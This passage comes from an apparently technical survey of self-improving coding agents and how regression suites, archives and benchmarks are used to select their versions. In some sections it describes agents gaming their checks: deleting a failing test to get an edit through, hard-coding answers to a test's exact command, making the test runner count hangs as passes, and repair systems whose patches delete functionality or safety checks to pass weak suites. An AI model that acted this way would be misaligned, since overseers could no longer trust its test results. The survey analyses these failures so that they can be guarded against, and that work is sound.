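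A strict no-regression rule accepts a candidate only if it can still do everything the current version can. Under this rule, every accepted version is fit for use, and a new failure can always be traced to the latest edit. But the rule also blocks any improvement whose first step makes the agent worse.

Suppose the agent's editing tool can only replace whole files, and its prompt tells the model to send whole files. A tool that replaces single lines would be faster and cause fewer mistakes. But if the agent changes only the tool, the model keeps sending whole files, the new tool rejects them, and the agent fails most of its tasks. A strict gate discards the new tool, although one more sentence in the prompt would have made it better than the old one. The agent could make both changes in a single edit, but only if it foresaw that it needed both. An archive keeps the worse version available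 as a parent, so a later edit can correct the prompt.

An agent that keeps an archive has more versions to test, and it spends some of its effort on versions whose descendants turn out to be no better. It also needs a rule for choosing which versions to build new ones from.

### SICA: the best version so far makes the next edit

The self-improving coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues, SICA, uses the simplest rule. It stores every version with its benchmark results. In each round, the best version so far looks through this record, picks an improvement and writes the next version, which SICA then runs on the benchmarks. "Best" means the highest utility, which for one problem is

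$$U=0.5\,p+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. SICA stops a run after 300 seconds and halves its utility. A correct solution that costs $2 and takes 120 seconds earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that gives up immediately at no cost earns 0.5, the same as one that solves the problem for $10 just before the time limit. So the formula gives an agent little reason to persist with expensive problems.

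Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model fees, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 51%. The rate fluctuated, from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Such a drop does little lasting harm, because SICA starts the next edit from its best earlier version.

SICA keeps an archive but always picks the highest-scoring version as the parent, so its selection is as greedy as a gate that accepts only higher scores. A version that reached the top by luck remains the parent until another version beats its inflated score. Hu and Tang suspected the same lock-in in single-line loops.

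### The Darwin Gödel Machine: sampling parents from an archive

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to give weaker versions a chance. It starts with one simple agent, which has a shell tool and a tool that views and replaces whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a parent at random from the archive. The chance of a draw is roughly proportional to the agent's score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has.
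2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature, and builds it into a copy of its code.
3. Run the copy on 10 benchmark tasks. Discard it if it doesn't compile or can no longer edit a codebase.
4. Run the survivors on 50 more tasks and add them to the archive, whatever their score.

The rule in step 1 often favours a weaker agent. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has five children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30% and has one child gets a weight of 30. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection. The rule is fixed, and the agents cannot edit it.

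In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits. The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents learned to edit by replacing strings, to view only some lines of a file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. There were also gains with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%.

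The full system outperformed two variants used to test its design. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents never improved the editing, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The second kept no archive and always edited its most recent working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder.

In the second comparison, the version without an archive had no gate and accepted any edit that left the agent able to change code. The comparison therefore shows that an archive is better than accepting almost everything, but not that it is better than a single line protected by a regression suite.

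Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A gate that rejected any version scoring below its parent would have removed both, and the final agent would not have existed in that form. Some of these drops may have been bad luck, because most versions ran on at most 60 tasks, but the gate would still have rejected them.

### Scores are poor predictors of descendants

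All this assumes that a good agent will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using completed family trees of agents. They measured the correlation between the score the system had used to select each version and the best result among that version's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score perfectly predicts the descendants' success, and 0 would mean that it has no predictive value.

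| Measure used for selection | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA's | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine's | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to versions with more test results. Without the weights, the gap on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.51 for the new measure against 0.44 and 0.41.

The new measure scores a version by its whole family. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and the quantity that matters for a search is the expected score of the best agent that a clade will eventually contain. Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling test results:

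$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests run on } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tests, but its two children pass only 4 of 20 each. Version B passes 24 of 60, and its two children pass 12 of 20 each. SICA would choose A, which passes 50% of its own tests to B's 40%. B scores higher on the pooled measure, because B and its children pass 48 of 100 tests, while A and its children pass 38.

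The Huxley-Gödel Machine then chooses a parent using Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a random number from a range of success rates that fit the clade's results, and it picks the version with the highest number. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes produces the highest number and is tried again. The system also tests versions one task at a time, so it can quickly abandon a child that performs badly. It creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. This allows about 24 versions after 200 tests and 55 after 800.

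The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA were each given 800 tests and the same starting agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. These scores are only two tasks apart, and SICA broke down before it had used half its budget, so they are weak evidence for the ranking. The difference in computation is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks outside that set.

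Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to each clade's true value could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's performance counts and that every edit uses the same amount of resources. In practice, the search has only estimates of these values, and pooling doesn't improve the estimate for a new version with no children.

### The breeder's equation

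Animal breeders have a formula for how much selection achieves in one generation:

$$R=h^2S.$$

The selection differential $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. For example, a cow may give a lot of milk because of good genes or good feed, but her calves inherit only the genes. The response $R$ is the change in the next generation's average that results from the selection.

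Luck in testing plays the part of the feed. Suppose a population of agents averages 40% on a benchmark, their true success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The heritability of the measured score is then

$$h^2=\frac{4^2}{4^2+6^2}\approx 0.31.$$

If the chosen parents scored 50%, $S$ is 10 points and $R$ is about 3. Exact copies of these parents would average 43% on new tests.

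Wang and colleagues found that a version's score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform, and noise in the scores may explain part of this. A score from a few dozen tasks is partly luck, so it would predict poorly even if good agents always made good parents. Pooling the results of a clade (a version and all its descendants) helps partly because it uses more tests. Their correlations are not heritabilities, because they compare a version with its best descendant rather than its average child.

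The analogy with cattle fails because every child of a self-modifying agent has a new edit, and all progress comes from these edits. The equation leaves out new mutations because in cattle they hardly change the average in one generation. If the average edit lowers the score by 4 points, the children in the example average 39%, slightly worse than the population before selection.

An agent needs only one good version of itself, unlike a breeder, who also wants a good herd. If the children's true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points around 39%, the best of ten will reach about 51%. So a parent whose children vary widely can be more useful than one whose children are slightly better on average, provided the tests can identify the best child.

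### The Mendel Gödel Machine: learning from other lineages

*Mendel Gödel Machine* tries to improve the edits themselves, rather than the way they are selected, by using more of what the archive contains. It chooses parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine but has three ways of making a child. In the first, which is the usual one, the parent studies one of its failures. In the second, the parent compares two of its own runs on different tasks, to tell a lasting weakness from a chance failure. In the third, the parent compares its run with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task. It works out what the other agent did better and builds that into its own code, without copying the other agent's.

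Comparing failed tasks might help the agent find the faulty part of its harness. In a simple model, each task depends on ten parts of the harness, so if one task fails, any of the ten may be faulty. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three parts with the first, the agent has only those three left to check. In simulations where comparisons didn't make repairs more accurate, the system did no better than its predecessor.

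With the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 tests, the system raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, against 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The gain on 60 Polyglot tasks was much larger, and removing one kind of comparison at a time gave these results:

| Ways of making a child | Polyglot score |
|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 50.8% |
| One failure (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
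| One failure, or two tasks | 74.6% |
| One failure, or two lineages | 79.7% |
| All three | 93.2% |

In the table, each comparison alone helps little, but using both adds 15 points. The two may work well in combination, but the system was run only a few times, so a lucky run could explain part of the gap. The final agent is certainly good, since it solved 93.3% of the 225 Polyglot tasks. Without further changes, it also raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%.

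In one case, an ability crossed between lineages. Two branches failed an exercise about chess queens that attack each other. One branch later learned to match the exact function names, values and error messages in the tests, and solved the exercise. An agent in the other branch studied the successful run, and its child then solved the exercise too.

The best Polyglot agent got its workflow from three edits. The first made it read the tests and existing interfaces before writing any code. The second made it list the required functions and error messages, write the solution, and check it against the list. The third added a loop that runs the task's tests, gives the output to the model and repairs the solution, up to five times. The search thus found that running tests is useful, but this loop tests the program the agent is writing for a user. It doesn't test the agent's harness or store anything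 for later rounds, so it is not a regression suite for the agent.

### ELITE: selection without running the candidates on tasks

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent doesn't have to test its new versions on tasks. Their system, ELITE, has a single line of descent. In each round, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of that code. The model then compares the seven implementations and identifies which work together, overlap, conflict, are incomplete or are too complicated. It then writes one new version of the original code that combines the best compatible ideas.

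In ELITE, for example, the parent's shell tool timed out on very long output and did not report whether a command had failed. One copy added the exit code, the number a command returns to signal success or failure, but still timed out. Another copy read the whole output but reported no exit code. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output and the correct exit code, 7.

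The model can also fix a flaw in a change as it adopts it. One copy made the editing tool accept approximate matches, so a request to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, changed `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version allows only differences in trailing spaces.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two archive systems, running each system three times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The archive systems selected agent versions using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. None of the searches used the other two benchmarks, which had 50 tasks each.

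| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during search | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other systems on the tasks they had used for selection, although it had never used those tasks. On the two unused benchmarks, it gained an average of 7.3 points, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 1.0 and the Darwin Gödel Machine lost 1.0. After about 800 task runs, the archive systems had gained almost nothing outside the 60 tasks they reused, which fits the evidence that reusing tests inflates scores. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did slightly worse than they did on SWE-bench Pro and better on the other two benchmarks.

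The result is also evidence against archives, since ELITE doesn't use one. In another variant, the agent ran all seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in every round and kept the best one. This greedy search along a single line of versions scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, more than either archive system, but the experiment was done only once and used up to 2,100 task runs. On the other two benchmarks it scored 70.0% and 62.0%, both lower than ELITE.

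ELITE also improves strong starting agents. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, a harness people had already refined, ten rounds raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. A capable model can apparently identify a harness's flaws from its code and choose good changes without measuring them.

But ELITE still relies on tests. Every copy has to compile, load its tools and stay within the permitted files. The combined version must also pass short trials, for example to check that each tool call gets an answer and that the agent stops within a set number of calls. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. This was the most damaging change they tried. ELITE is therefore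 strong evidence against selecting on a small set of reused tasks, but it supports testing the harness itself with repeatable tests that take little compute.

Such basic checks don't prevent regressions. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, five accepted versions together raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 86.7%, but two of them were worse than the version they replaced, and ELITE had no way to detect this. Each run also lasted only ten rounds. Reading the code may work best at first, when a harness has visible faults such as a missing exit code, and less well when the remaining problems appear only in use.

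### What these systems select on

None of the five systems selects on a regression suite that the agent wrote.

| System | Parent of the next version | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | The best version so far | SWE-bench, LiveCodeBench and two benchmarks that the researchers built |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A random draw that favours high scores and few children | SWE-bench or Polyglot |
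| Huxley-Gödel Machine | A random draw that favours successful clades | SWE-bench or Polyglot |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The same draw, with evidence from other tasks or lineages | SWE-bench or Polyglot |
| ELITE | The latest accepted version | The model's reading of the code, and fixed checks |

A partial exception is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which, as Ren and colleagues mention, changes its evaluation criteria during the search.

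The advantages of outside benchmarks are that people supplied the expected results and the tasks resemble the work users want done. But these benchmarks are slow and noisy, and the agent can't tell from a lower score which behaviour it has lost. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used about 40 minutes of CPU time per SWE-bench test, including the time spent making new versions. A regression suite like those of Cheng and colleagues gives a result in seconds and shows which behaviour has changed.

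### A regression suite as a filter before the archive

The suite could first remove broken versions with little compute, and the benchmark could then compare the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar when it discards agents that can no longer edit code. In ELITE's first accepted round, six of the seven copies solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks, and the seventh solved 3%. A suite that tests the agent's main tools might have detected the seventh copy's failure in seconds.

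If the filter rejected every version with a failing test, however, it would bring back the strict rule and remove the stepping stones that an archive is meant to keep. The agent can avoid this by setting a lower standard for parents than for the version in use:

1. Choose a parent from the archive and let it make an edit, with a statement of purpose and a fail-to-pass test.
2. Run a small set of essential tests, for example that the agent can start, edit a file and read a command's output, and that it respects its permissions. Discard any version that fails one after repair.
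3. Run the rest of the suite and store the results with the version. A version that fails some of these tests may still enter the archive as a parent.
4. Run the versions in the archive on benchmark tasks, with more runs for promising clades.
5. Put a version to use only if it passes the whole suite and does well enough on the benchmark.

For example, the shell tool's first time limit fixed the hang but killed the three-minute build. Under these rules, the version with that limit could not become the active version, but it could stay in the archive with a note of the failed test, and a later edit could correct it.

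An archive also complicates the suite, because its branches have different abilities. A test for a feature added in one branch will fail in a branch that never had the feature, and this failure is not a regression. Each version should therefore inherit its ancestors' tests. If it includes an idea from another lineage, as in the Mendel Gödel Machine, it should inherit the tests for that idea too. The essential tests apply to every branch, so an error in one of them could remove good versions anywhere in the archive.

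## Maintaining the suite as it grows

Features that work alone can fail together, so an agent that keeps adding features also has to test combinations. Suppose the shell tool puts a command's error message at the end of its output, and a later edit makes the harness cut the end off long outputs. Each feature passes its own test, but when a command with long output fails, the model no longer receives the error message. A set of $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so going from 20 features to 40 doubles the number of single-feature tests but raises the number of pair tests from 190 to 780.

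At ten seconds per test, the whole suite takes 35 minutes with 20 features and over two hours with 40. An agent that adds one feature per round and reruns everything will have run 11,480 tests by round 40. Tests that run the whole agent on a task cost far more. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one run of GPT 5.2 Codex on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $225. At that price, a 40-feature suite of 820 such tests would cost about $370 per candidate. Most of the 780 pairs of features probably never interact, but the agent doesn't know in advance which ones do.

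Coding agents also tend to add tests faster than they remove them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged code changes in 391 Java projects. For changes of the same size in the same project, those made with an agent's help had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests and 0.51 to 0.77 times the odds of deleting them, compared with those made without an agent.

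Software engineers have several ways to keep a large suite affordable, and almost all of them can let a regression through.

### Running only the tests a change can affect

If an edit touches only the shell tool, the agent can skip tests that never use that tool. This requires a map from code to tests. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a program that reads a Python project and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise them. The program writes this map to a text file, where the agent looks up the tests for the files it has changed.

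On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a small model broke 6.08% of previously passing tests without the map and 1.82% with it. Telling the model to write tests first, without giving it the map, raised the figure to 9.94%. These results depend on very few tasks. The model broke 407 fewer tests with the map, but two tasks account for 390 of these, and on one of them the agent with the map submitted no patch. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30.2% without the map and 33.3% with it. Three tasks also account for 603 of the 799 tests broken under the test-first instructions, so the trial is weak evidence against writing tests first.

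A map from code to tests can also be incomplete. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 314 cases from ten Java projects in which developers changed both the code and its tests. Tracing every structural dependency found only 66% of the affected tests.

The gap is likely to be wider in an agent's harness, where some parts affect each other only through the model. If an edit rewords the shell tool's time-out message, the model may rerun the same command instead of trying another one. No function call connects the message to that decision, so the map will not list the tests that could reveal the change in behavior. After a change to any text the model reads, the agent should run tests of the whole agent as well as tests of the edited function.

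### Sampling slow tests and choosing their order

When a full benchmark is too expensive, the agent can run a sample of its tasks. One method that Asgari and colleagues tried groups tasks by features such as repository, length and whether they include an error report, then takes one task from each group in turn. With GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 tasks chosen this way cost $47, compared with $225 for all 500, and the measured success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full benchmark's.

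A sample of the suite's tasks can give a misleading success rate. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by how often earlier versions of the agent solved them, then picks the tasks in each group on which the agent's recorded behaviour was most typical. A 10% sample cuts the text the model processes by about 90%, and the median error in the estimated success rate is below five percentage points. But the largest error was about nine points, enough to hide a fall from 60% to 52%. Choosing tasks at random within the groups can produce much larger errors. One random draw of 12 tasks included only tasks the agent had solved, so it gave a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 43%.

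Both methods are designed to estimate the overall success rate, which is a poor way to detect the loss of a single ability. If only three of the 500 tasks need that ability, a random sample of 100 leaves out all three about half the time.

The agent can also start with the tests that are most likely to fail. It will still reject every candidate that the full suite would reject, as long as it runs the remaining tests before accepting one. This order saves time only on rejected candidates, and if the agent stops at the first failure, it has less information for a repair.

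Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each task, then ran the fifth rated hardest. GPT 5.2 Codex failed 53.0% of these tasks, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. These failures help a developer study an agent's weaknesses, but many don't help decide whether to keep a change, because the agent's current version fails the same tasks. To find regressions early, the agent should start with tests that its current version passes and that either exercise the changed code or have caught a regression before.

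### Removing redundant tests

A test looks redundant if the remaining tests run all the same lines of code. *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens after such tests are removed. In one project, a standard method cut the suite from 753 tests to 334. A later change made exactly one test in the full suite fail, and the method had removed that test.

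In 1,478 failed test runs across 32 projects, reduced suites missed at least one fault in up to 52.2% of runs. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that each failing test reveals a separate fault. The size of the cut and the loss of coverage were both poor predictors of how many later faults a reduced suite would miss, which is more troubling for an agent.

Ruland and Lochau (2022) illustrate why with an example in *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*. A function meant to find the last position of a number in a list has two bugs: it never checks the last entry, and it accepts smaller numbers as matches.

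1. One test looks for 4 in the list 5, 5, 3. The right answer is "not found", and the function returns it, because it never reaches the 3.
2. Another test looks for 0 in the list 0, 1, 0. Together with a test of an empty list, it covers every branch of the code, so the first test seems redundant and the developer deletes it.
3. The second test fails because of the skipped entry, and the developer fixes that bug. Now the second test passes.
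4. The function still accepts smaller numbers. The deleted test would now fail, because the function reaches the 3 and reports it as a 4.

The first test became useful only after the code changed. An agent can keep such tests by moving them from the check it runs every round to a slower, less frequent one. SRT's fixed number of checks also limits the amount of testing, but it left some old behaviour unchecked.

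### Tests that fail at random

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The shell tool's build test could become flaky on a busy machine, where the build might print nothing for more than 60 seconds. As a suite grows, so does the chance that at least one flaky test fails in any given round and blocks a good candidate.

The Chromium browser project reruns a failed test up to five times and blocks the change only if every attempt fails. This removes nearly all false alarms but hides intermittent faults. If an edit makes a tool fail in half of its runs, the chance of six failures in a row is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, so the rule almost always lets the edit through. Many regressions in an agent lower a success rate without reducing it to zero. For tests that involve the model, the gate should therefore compare the failure rates of the incumbent and the candidate.

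Ignoring flaky tests is also risky. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examines 10,000 consecutive test runs at Chromium. Tests that had also been flaky at some point exposed more than a third of the regressions. Programs that predict which tests are flaky were 99.2% precise, yet a team that ignored failures of the tests they flagged would have missed about 76% of the regressions. An isolated test should therefore keep running, with its results recorded, until someone removes the cause of the random failures. For the build test, the remedy could be a simulated clock.

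Finding flaky tests takes many reruns. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites an earlier study that used 10,000 reruns. In that study, 10 reruns detected about 26% of the flaky tests, 100 detected about 45%, and 1,000 detected about 67%.

### When to retire a test

Sometimes an old test fails because the agent changed the behaviour on purpose. Suppose it raises the shell tool's limit from 60 silent seconds to 300, so that long calculations can finish. This affects the suite in three ways, for which Shang and colleagues use the terms breaking, stale and missing:

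| Effect | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | The test with the waiting command fails, because the tool no longer returns within 65 seconds | Change the expected time |
| Stale | A test that a 50-second silent command survives still passes, but no longer comes near the limit | Lengthen the command |
| Missing | No test runs a four-minute silent calculation | Write one |

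Stale tests are the hardest to notice. A developer of the HTML library jsoup changed how it indents its output. Several tests failed, but one removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it still passed without checking the new layout.

Coding agents mostly maintain tests by running them and fixing whatever fails, which works for broken tests but cannot reveal stale or missing ones. Shang and colleagues tested how well seven combinations of agent and model found the tests affected by a code change. F1 scores ranged from 45.7% to 49.4% overall and averaged about 36% for stale tests.

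If the statement written before the edit lists the tested behaviour as due to change, a new test should replace the old one. A test should be removed without a replacement only if its feature is removed. Version control keeps the old test, so the test can be restored if a later version brings the feature back.

The agent proposing a change should not be free to decide by itself whether to delete a test. The failing test may be the only thing blocking its edit, and deleting a test is usually less work than repairing the edit. Even a model with no such incentive may judge badly. *REACCEPT* (2024) reports that a language model tended to assume that any change to a program made the related tests obsolete. Current models may do better, but a loop that selects any edit that passes the suite will also select edits that pass only because a test was deleted.

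If deletion were banned, tests of abandoned features would block every later version. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed. A workable compromise is to let the agent request a deletion and have a separate process or a person check the request against the statement of purpose. The old test stays in force until that decision.

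### The Kitchen Loop: a suite that grows with the product

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these methods and ran for seven weeks on two commercial products, a toolkit for automated trading on blockchains and a product that generates signals about market events. In each round, a language model tries to use the product as a customer would, reports what breaks, writes fixes, and merges them after other models review them. The round ends with a regression check.

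The loop draws its scenarios from three tiers. About 30% use a single feature on a single platform, where any failure is serious. Another 50% combine features, and the last 20% attempt something the product cannot yet do, to find out what is missing. When the loop builds a missing feature, the first tier gains at most one scenario per platform, but the second gains a combination with every existing feature, so it grows as the number of pairs does. The loop keeps up by testing core features on the main platforms first. For the trading toolkit, the share of combinations tested rose from about 5% to about 50%.

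The trading toolkit's suite grew as follows over 122 rounds:

| | Start | Round 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, each of a small piece of code | about 6,400 | 10,913 |
| Demonstration trading strategies | 13 | 62 |
| Quick check | about 25 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Full check | about 90 minutes | about 150 minutes |

The quick check runs one scenario per platform in every round, and the full check runs all scenarios once a week. Roy expects the full check to take about four hours by round 200, although at the measured growth of half a minute per round it would take just over three. The loop also archives outdated strategies and runs unit tests in parallel.

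With a weekly full check, some faults can go unnoticed for up to a week, during which the loop merges about 145 changes. If one of them caused the failure, the agent can find it by testing the version halfway through the list and repeating this on the half that contains the fault. This takes about eight tests. By then, however, other changes may depend on the faulty one.

### Bad inputs and pause rules

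The second product's signals depend on live market data, so the loop cannot replay them and compare results. Instead, it tests its own quality checks by mixing deliberately bad signals with the real ones. Some of the bad signals are obviously wrong, such as a yield of 999,999%. Others are true but out of date, draw a false conclusion from real data, or mix true and invented claims.

The checks caught every obviously bad signal from the start, but for more than 70 rounds they caught only a third of the outdated ones. A panel of three language models gave inconsistent verdicts and did not raise that rate. The loop solved the problem by adding fixed rules, such as a list of old news stories, and from round 124 the checks caught every bad signal. Because the loop wrote these rules for failures it had already encountered, new bad signals would give a better estimate of what the checks miss than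 the perfect score does.

Five rules determine when the loop should slow down or stop:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The regression check fails in three consecutive rounds | Pause |
| A quality measure falls for three consecutive rounds | Warn the operator |
| The checks accept an obviously bad signal | Warn the operator |
| More than ten changes are waiting to merge | Start nothing new until fewer than five remain |
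| Ten consecutive rounds produce no changes | Only monitor, and alert a person |

Only the last two rules are fully automatic, and both concern the amount of work rather than its quality. The first rule is also lenient. The trading toolkit gained about six changes per round, so the loop could merge a dozen more between the first failed check and the pause. A self-modifying agent should stop sooner, because a faulty version of the agent would be writing those changes.

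### The service with 38 passing tests

Before merging, the loop also checks that no files have disappeared unexpectedly, which would catch a deleted test file. The loop needed another safeguard against tests that pass but check the wrong thing.

An agent in the loop built a web service for trying out trading strategies on past data. It wrote 38 unit tests covering how the service routes requests, tracks jobs, stores data and limits its load. All of them passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. The agent had never connected the part that runs the strategies to its sources of prices and fees, so the service accepted every job and then failed immediately.

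Roy responded by adding a separate evaluator. The agent that builds a feature must write a card listing exact commands that any user could follow and their expected outputs, including at least one bad input that the product should reject. The evaluator, a fresh agent, receives only the card and a clean copy of the product, and carries out the steps without editing anything. The loop then checks whether any product files have changed. The evaluator uses the weakest model available, because a stronger one might infer what an incomplete card meant, and the gap would go unnoticed.

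For the broken service, such a card would have to include steps to start it, submit a job and wait for results, and the evaluator would see the job fail. But the builder still chooses what goes on the card, so both agents may miss a case the builder did not think of. Roy lists the evaluator's benefit as a hypothesis for others to test and does not report how many faults the evaluator caught.

### What "no regressions detected" covers

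The loop merged more than 1,094 changes over more than 285 rounds, and its regression check detected no regressions in them. Roy states that this result covers only faults the check can detect in changes the loop merged.

Some regressions occurred when two changes edited the same lines. The model that combined them sometimes silently undid earlier work, and a person had to notice and restore it. Roy says this was the most common reason people intervened. The check was also incomplete at times. For about 20 rounds, the demonstration strategies ran without a key they needed to reach outside data. On the second product, the loop tested an outdated copy of the code for at least five rounds, so it tested none of its merged fixes.

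Roy also built the system and wrote the report, which does not compare it with a loop that lacked these safeguards. The report is good evidence that a loop can keep producing usable changes for weeks with little human help, but it does not show how often those changes break something.

It is even weaker evidence about self-modification, because most of the changes were to the two products. The loop fixed more than 17 bugs in its own tools, but the regression check tested the products, and faults in the tools often lasted for several rounds. One error in reading the computer's free memory blocked all merging for five rounds, and another lost the loop's reports for six. After the 20 rounds without the data key, the loop added a check before each run that the key is present, which is in effect a regression test for its own harness.

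## Keeping the tests independent of the code they judge

Even a large, fast suite with no random failures is a poor guide if the code under test has influenced the result. An agent can write code that passes the tests without doing the task, or it can alter or bypass the check. If one model writes both the code and the tests, it may overlook the same case in both.

All of this could happen with the shell tool's waiting-command test. A tool hard-coded to return a time-out message for the test's exact command would pass, although every other waiting command would still hang. If an edit made the test runner count a hang as a pass, the old tool would pass. And if the model didn't account for long, silent calculations when writing the tool, it probably won't test for them either.

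### Code that fits the tests

Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch overfitted if it passes the tests but breaks or ignores behaviour the tests don't check. The problem was known long before language models could write code. GenProg, an early repair system, built patches by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program, and stopped when the program passed every test. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that GenProg had produced correct patches for only 2 of the 105.

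Some of the tests checked only that the program finished without an error code, whatever it printed. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some patches removed safety checks and introduced security holes.

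Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Deleting a feature is often the easiest way to pass a suite that barely tests it. A human developer would rarely fix a bug that way, so people writing tests for human developers have little reason to check for it.

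When Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts and added tests that exposed each bad patch, GenProg found no patches. Its edits could produce a correct patch for very few of the defects. Language models can make far better edits, so a modern loop is more likely to find patches that pass a strong suite.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting with two independent test suites for each program. They had GenProg and a similar tool repair 998 faulty versions of small programs written by students, using one suite, and then tested the patches with the other. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches, and tests that an instructor wrote from the requirements led to better patches than tests that a program generated from a reference solution.

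When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests in the other suite as to fix them. A self-modifying agent is usually in this position, since its current version passes nearly all its tests. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, even though they saw only how many tests they had passed.

Later work found the same problem in other languages and methods. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) examined 84 patches that passed their tests and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. Le, Thung and colleagues found overfitting in systems that derive patches from a logical analysis of the program instead of searching by trial and error. Extra tests only partly help. *Astor* (2018) describes one filter that added automatically generated inputs and caught 321 of 427 overfitted patches, and another that blocked 56.3% of incorrect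 patches and no correct ones.

### Agents that alter or evade the check

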